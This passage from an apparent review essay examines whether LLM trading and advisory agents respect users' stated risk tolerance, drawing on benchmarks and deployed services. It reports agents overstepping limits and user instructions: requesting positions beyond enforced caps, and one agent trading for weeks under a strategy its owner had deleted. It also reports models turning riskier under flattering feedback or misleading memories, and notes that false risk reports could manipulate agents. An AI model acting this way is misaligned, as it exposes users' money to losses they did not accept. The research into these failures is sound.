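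The risk-averse label thus changed the strategy, but a user who asked for boldness might have got the default one. Whether a full warehouse is cautious is also debatable. It protects a shop from running out but exposes it to losses on unsold goods. The right response therefore depends on which loss the owner fears more, which the label "risk-averse" does not specify.

The other experiment put ten GPT-5.2 agents in a prediction market, where traders can buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, told five agents that they had high risk tolerance and the other five that theirs was medium. Each agent started with $10,000 and private evidence about the event's probability. The agents traded for ten rounds and kept a record of all earlier rounds.

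When the event was four days away, high-tolerance agents eventually held more than 80% of their wealth in contracts, and medium-tolerance agents about 65%. When it was two years away and the contracts paid no interest, these shares stayed below 50% and 20%. This drop is reasonable because cash would have earned a safe 8% over the two years. Paying interest on the contracts reversed most of the drop.

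The two groups therefore differed in the right direction, but 65% may be high for a "medium" profile. If a contract cost 94 cents and an agent believed it had a 96% chance of paying $1, an agent with an r of 1 should put a third of its wealth into such contracts. A share of 65% would suit an r of about 0.39, and 80% would suit an r of about 0.26. The prompt also told all agents to maximise their final wealth, which may have made them follow their profiles less closely.

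The share of wealth in contracts is a crude measure of risk because it counts a long shot the same as a near certainty. A sample transcript in Maresca opens with the instructions for a medium-tolerance agent, which include avoiding "excessive risk". At the end of trading, the agent shown had 35% of its wealth in contracts priced at six cents each. That price implied about a 94% chance that the contracts would become worthless.

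The experiment is least informative about cautious users, because Maresca left out low-tolerance agents after they rarely traded in a pilot. The agents also had to respond only to changing prices, never to a final win or loss, because the event was resolved after the last round.

### Plans outside finance

Plans for travel, deliveries or building projects involve the same problem, but tests that state a user's risk tolerance and check a whole plan against it seem to be very rare. The closest published results cover only single route choices. In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 ten traveller profiles, such as a cautious retired worker on the way to hospital and a vlogger who welcomes uncertainty. GPT-5 then chose between two routes with the same average travel time, one of which had less variable travel times.

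The five cautious profiles took the steadier route 90% of the time when the choice was about how early they would arrive, but only 56% of the time when it was about how late they would be. In one case, the steadier route was certain to be at least five minutes late, while the other had a 30% chance of being on time. The retired worker, described as averse to variable travel times, took the steadier route in only 17% of those trials.

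Han and colleagues treat the shift as a success because they aimed to simulate people, who also tend to gamble when they face losses. For an assistant, it could be a failure, since the traveller had asked for stable travel times. It could also be good judgement, if any delay would make the patient miss the appointment. The profile doesn't rank stable travel times against making the appointment.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses a longer task, where agents with bold, neutral or cautious personas make 120 choices under threat from two simulated predators. The instructions don't state how likely an attack is, so the agents have to learn this as they go. An agent that grows more cautious after an attack may therefore have learned about the danger without changing its attitude to risk.

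A test of a whole plan would need to check the combined risk of its steps. Suppose a user accepts at most a 10% chance of missing a wedding. A route with three independent connections, each with a 10% chance of failure, is too risky, because the chance of missing at least one is 27%. Each connection would need a failure rate of about 3.5% or less. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), simulated travellers already tell a planning agent what they must have and what they reject. They could also state a maximum chance of arriving late, and given known delay rates, a researcher could calculate from the finished itinerary whether the agent had kept to it.

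## Agents that trade or advise over long periods

Some companies now let people hand money to a language model that trades for weeks without supervision. A user tells such an agent how much risk she wants, and the agent then has to apply her answer to thousands of situations she never considered. She can describe her risk tolerance in her own words, such as "trade carefully and avoid big losses", or choose a numerical setting, such as a risk level of 2 out of 5. The company can also enforce a limit with ordinary software outside the model that shrinks or rejects any order that breaks the limit.

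A risk setting and a limit enforced by software can both appear as sliders on the user's screen. The setting may reach the model only as a line in its prompt, which the model can misinterpret or fail to follow, like any other text. If the software works, the limit holds regardless of what the model writes.

### Thousands of agents with the same five settings

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two trading services that their own laboratory, DX Research Group, built. On DX Terminal Pro, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B managed each one for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents traded 12 highly volatile tokens and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. A later service, DXAP, had 500 to 599 agents between June and mid-August 2026, with about 100 active at a time.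 They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and let traders borrow to enlarge their bets. Most of these agents started with $10,000 in simulated money and traded at live prices.

Both services let users set trading frequency, risk tolerance, trade size, holding period and diversification, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Users could also describe a strategy in their own words.

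On DXAP, the clearest measure of risk is leverage, the size of a position divided by the money staked on it. At a leverage of 5, a $1,000 stake controls a $5,000 position, so a 1% change in price changes the stake by 5%. If losses use up nearly the whole stake, the exchange closes the position, which traders call liquidation.

Each additional level of the risk setting was associated with an increase of 0.425 in leverage. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the rank correlation between that figure and the leverage the agent used was 0.84. Users who asked for more leverage usually got more, but not necessarily the amount they asked for, since even agents that always used half the requested leverage would have a rank correlation of 1.

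Leverage rose with the risk setting, as it should, but going from level 1 to level 5 added only 1.7. If the middle level corresponded to a leverage of 5, the median for all positions, leverage would be about 4.2 at the lowest level and 5.9 at the highest, or 1.4 times as much. In Charles Schwab's model portfolios, an aggressive investor holds 2.7 times as much in stocks as a conservative one. DXAP users could widen the difference with the trade size setting, but only if they realised that the risk setting had such a small effect.

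Each agent mostly kept to its own level of leverage. Differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage, while recent profits and losses had no comparable effect. This is better than one would expect from the loss chasing seen in some controlled gambling games.

### Steady leverage and unsteady risk

Risk varies even when leverage stays steady, because some markets move much more than others. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours. The typical hourly swing in the table is the volatility multiplied by the leverage.

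| Market | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Typical hourly swing in the stake | Positions liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5.0 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Next | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Next | 0.70% | 5.0 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Next | 0.94% | 5.0 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Next | 1.22% | 5.0 | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5.0 | 8.8% | 4.3% |

With a $1,000 stake, a user would typically gain or lose about $15 an hour in the calmest markets and $88 in the most volatile, so the same setting carried 5.7 times the risk. Agents also took larger positions in volatile markets, with a median of $5,000 in the most volatile group and $3,500 in the calmest. With those positions, the typical hourly gain or loss would be about eight times as large in the most volatile markets.

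To keep the hourly swing at 1.5%, an agent in the most volatile markets would have had to cut its leverage to about 0.9, which requires no borrowing. The simple portfolio rule calls for an even larger cut because it makes position size inversely proportional to the square of volatility. An investor with constant risk tolerance should take the same position in the most volatile markets as in the calmest only if the expected return is about 32 times higher. The median position instead lost 0.98% in the most volatile group and 0.11% in the calmest.

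These figures overstate the danger to the whole account, since each stake was usually a small part of it. A $5,000 position at a leverage of 5 requires a $1,000 stake, a tenth of the starting balance, so an 8.8% swing in the stake is about 0.9% of the account. But a user who was comfortable with the swings in calm markets had no reason to expect the larger ones.

Most liquidations involved a high trading frequency, although that setting doesn't mention risk. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from trend-following agents with their trading frequency set to 5, the maximum. These agents held about 11% of all positions and lost their stake in roughly 18% of them, compared with 1.4% for all other agents. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations. A company therefore needs to check a user's risk profile against the combined effect of all the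 user's settings. Lowering the frequency might not have prevented these losses, because the users who chose the maximum may also have written more reckless strategies.

Barton and colleagues also tried to make agents more careful by prompting them to calculate and state, before opening a position, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did this in 45% of cases but chose the same position sizes. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, since agents may have been more likely to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Requiring the calculation for a random half of trades would have shown more clearly whether it had any effect.

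The researchers were evaluating systems they had built, although they report many unflattering results, including that the median DX Terminal Pro account ended with about half its money and that the DXAP agents lost money overall. Most of the evidence is observational, because users chose their own settings. DXAP's simulated exchange charged no financing costs and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real one, so real losses would have come sooner. People may also choose bolder settings for paper money than for their savings. Relative to account size, DXAP agents' positions were typically over four times as large as those of human traders on the real exchange.

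### When a user's text and settings conflict

A user might set the trading frequency to its lowest level but write "never miss an opportunity" in her strategy. In such conflicts, agents on DX Terminal Pro mostly followed the setting. At the lowest level, they traded on 1.51% of the occasions when they could have, and insistent text raised this to 3.95%. Agents on DXAP followed the text instead, trading far more often than the setting called for if the strategy demanded it. The same laboratory had given both services the same five settings, so a user could not have known from the screen which instruction her agent would follow.

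These comparisons concern trading frequency, but a risk level of 2 could also conflict with an instruction like "go all in on your best idea". Barton and colleagues argue that designers should deliberately choose which instruction takes priority, because users regard settings as commitments. The agent could also ask the user which to follow. Asking worked well when Bakshi and colleagues gave models two conflicting answers from the same client. An agent that trades overnight can't always wait for a reply, but following the more cautious instruction until the user answers would limit losses. The user can usually increase a position the next morning but can't recover money already lost.

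A written instruction is also harder to withdraw than a setting stored outside the model, because copies of the instruction can survive in the agent's notes, while the setting has only one current value. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later.

### Old preferences in an agent's memory

Long-running assistants often save facts about their users, which gives them another way to misjudge risk tolerance. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when some of their saved memories are misleading. One failure it describes is treating a person's past risk-taking as a fixed trait. In the paper's example, a user says she has held on through rough markets and asks about a fund that triples the movements of the S&P 500. The assistant replies that the fund could suit her,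 given her record. But holding an ordinary fund through a 10% fall doesn't show that she would tolerate a fall of around 30% or could afford one.

In another example, the assistant overlooks a possible change in the user's risk capacity. A parent who has just returned to work after having a baby asks whether to keep investing $650 a month, and the assistant says yes without checking whether the family's income or expenses have changed.

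The benchmark has 108 such questions on topics from finance to health. Each comes with five saved memories, three of them misleading. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of the questions with these memories and 27% without any. Two more rounds of related questions followed, with each answer added to the memory. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 49% in the first round to 59% in the third. When a simulated user praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones, its failure rate reached 78%.

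A warning in the prompt not to follow unsafe memories reduced the average first-round failure rate from 76% to 56%. Letting models search the web and correct their memories usually worked better, and cut Gemini's rate to 19%. Only 15 of the questions are about finance, and Xie and colleagues give no separate results for them. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where most saved memories are presumably accurate.

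User complaints are harder to interpret when they concern risk tolerance. A user who calls the advice too cautious may be expressing a real preference, which a good adviser should take into account. She may also just regret missing a gain, and would have complained about recklessness if the market had fallen. An agent that became bolder after every such complaint would tend to take the most risk after prices had risen. It would do better to record the complaint with its date and recent market movements, and ask her again later.

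### Five simulated years of advice

An adviser that doesn't trade can still change how much risk a client takes, because each conversation affects what she does next. In *SHIJIANBENCH*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked these effects in a simulation of the Chinese fund market from February 2021 to January 2026. They created 27 investors, one for each combination of three risk profiles, three levels of financial knowledge and three levels of wealth, and tuned their behaviour to match broad patterns among 7,199 real users. Each investor went through the same market once with an adviser and once without. The table shows scores for investor outcomes, which combine returns and risk control, and for the quality of the advisers' messages.

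| Adviser | Investor outcomes | Message quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information only | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| General rules of prudence | 60.5 | 20.8 |
| Fixed suitability rules | 64.9 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.1 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Fin-R1 (finance model) | 58.7 | 51.0 |
| FinGPT-MT (finance model) | 58.9 | 41.7 |

The suitability rules are a simple program that adjusts its guidance to the investor's risk profile, holdings, cash and recent losses. The program did at least as well for investors as the best language models, even though an AI judge rated the models' messages much higher. A client who chose an adviser by how well it wrote could therefore choose badly. The two small models specialised in finance did worse than an adviser that only supplied neutral information.

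Every adviser passed the compliance check, which covers advice that conflicts with an investor's stated constraints, so the check can't be used to rank advisers by how well their advice fits clients. The outcome score can't be used for this either, because it doesn't compare the risk each investor took with the risk their profile called for. It also gives cautious investors a weight of only 5%, their share of the real users. If an adviser's score fell by 15 points for every cautious investor and stayed the same for the rest, the average would fall by about 0.75 points, the gap between the fixed rules and the best models.

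### The model or the software around it

A company that wants to control how much risk its agents take needs to know whether to change the model or the software around it. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Agent Market Arena, a live test run in August and September 2025. The study combined five models with four agent frameworks, the software that determines what a model sees, what it remembers and whether several copies debate a decision. Each day, every agent chose to buy, sell or hold Tesla shares, BioMarin shares, Bitcoin and Ether.

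Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework affected results much more than the model did. But one framework, HedgeFundAgent, has identical results for all five models on all four assets, to two decimal places. Either the model made no difference to its decisions or there is a mistake in the data. Excluding HedgeFundAgent, the conclusion doesn't hold for Tesla, where the gap between the best and worst returns averaged 40 percentage points when only the model changed and 42 when only the framework changed.

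Returns are also a poor guide to how much risk an agent took. Volatility is a better one, and it also varied by model. In the TradeAgent framework, the annual volatility of Tesla trading ranged from 22% with GPT-4o to 51% with GPT-4.1. However, investors control risk mainly by choosing the size of their positions, which these agents couldn't do.

DXAP provides better evidence that software can change an agent's choices, though only choices of what to buy. Its agents saw a list of the three assets with the largest recent gains, and they bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The two assets were otherwise very similar, so the display probably caused the difference. Nearly all active DXAP agents ran on one Qwen model, so its live trading can't be used to compare models. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three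 models and found no measurable difference in decision quality, but the models differed in how often they repeated a choice. When they had to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its asset or direction between repeats 35% of the time, and two Qwen models did so 90% to 95% of the time.

Software that can overrule the model determines how much risk is taken. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, used TradeArena, a test system in which a separate program cuts any position that exceeds its limits. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made 52 weekly decisions about how much to put into the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether. All five often asked for more than the limits allowed. In another test with 51 stocks, GPT-5.5 tried to put a combined 160% of the fund into Alphabet's two classes of shares, which move almost identically, and the program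 cut this to about 10%.

Xue argues that telling models about these cuts can teach them to stay closer to the limits. With accurate reports, the total position the models asked for fell over the year by an average of 48% of the fund. But it also fell by 44% with no reports and by 55% with made-up reports, so most of the decline must have had another cause, such as the models' trading losses. Accurate reports did have some benefit late in the year, when the program had to cut positions worth 47% of the fund on average, compared with 57% without reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for more than half of that difference, and each model had only one run per condition.

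Three models asked for smaller positions, by 3.5% to 13.5% of the fund, when they received false reports of serious risk violations. The smallest change, for GPT-5.5, is no larger than the difference between two of its runs with accurate reports. The larger changes suggest that a faulty or malicious report could make an agent take less risk than its user wants.

### What enforced limits cost

Xue also tested limits on a rule-based trading program, using the same three assets over four overlapping two-year periods. The average return was 9% with the limits and 25.5% without, while the worst fall from a peak was 37% with the limits and 51% without. The results varied a lot between periods. From 2021 to 2023, the limits reduced the program's loss from 35% to 16%. From 2024 to 2026, they reduced its gain from 40% to 2% and made its worst fall slightly larger.

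Limits can fail to reduce risk partly because capping each position doesn't cap the risk of the whole portfolio. In the simulated markets, the default cap was 35% per asset. With three assets, an agent could still invest all of a cautious user's money, with 70% of it in two cryptocurrencies that tend to fall together, without breaking any rule.

A limit works better if it applies to the quantity the user cares about. For DXAP's leveraged trades, the software could calculate

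maximum leverage = largest acceptable hourly swing / hourly volatility

With an acceptable swing of 1.5% of the stake, the formula gives a maximum leverage of about 5 in the calmest markets and 0.9 in the most volatile. Barton and colleagues recommend adjusting leverage to volatility in the software that places orders, rather than asking the model to do it. Since the formula would have to use recent volatility, it would still react too late when a calm market suddenly became volatile.

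They also estimated the effect of automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, but the agents would still have lost money. About 60% of the improvement would have come from positions that had ended in liquidation. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without automatic closing orders, so a company that relies on enforced limits has to check that they are active.

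A cap on stocks can't make an overly cautious agent take enough risk, even if the software always enforces it. Suppose a saver with a high risk tolerance should have 75% of his money in stocks, and the software caps the share at 80%. An agent that keeps him at 30% for twenty years never exceeds the cap, and raising it to 90% would change nothing. The software would also need a minimum, such as 70%, and would have to buy stocks whenever the share fell below it.

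A minimum stock allocation is more dangerous to automate than a maximum because it forces the agent to buy. The agent would keep putting the saver's money into stocks even if he had just lost his job and would need the money soon. He needs an easy way to change the range, and the agent should be able to pause purchases and ask him about his circumstances. It should not be able to raise the maximum without his approval.

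With a range this narrow, ordinary software sets how much risk the saver takes. The model would find out what he wants, choose investments within the range and explain them. The results from Gong and colleagues fit this split, since fixed rules matched the best models on investor outcomes but the models wrote better messages. The split would be harder to apply to a travel plan or a career decision, where software usually can't reliably measure the risk.
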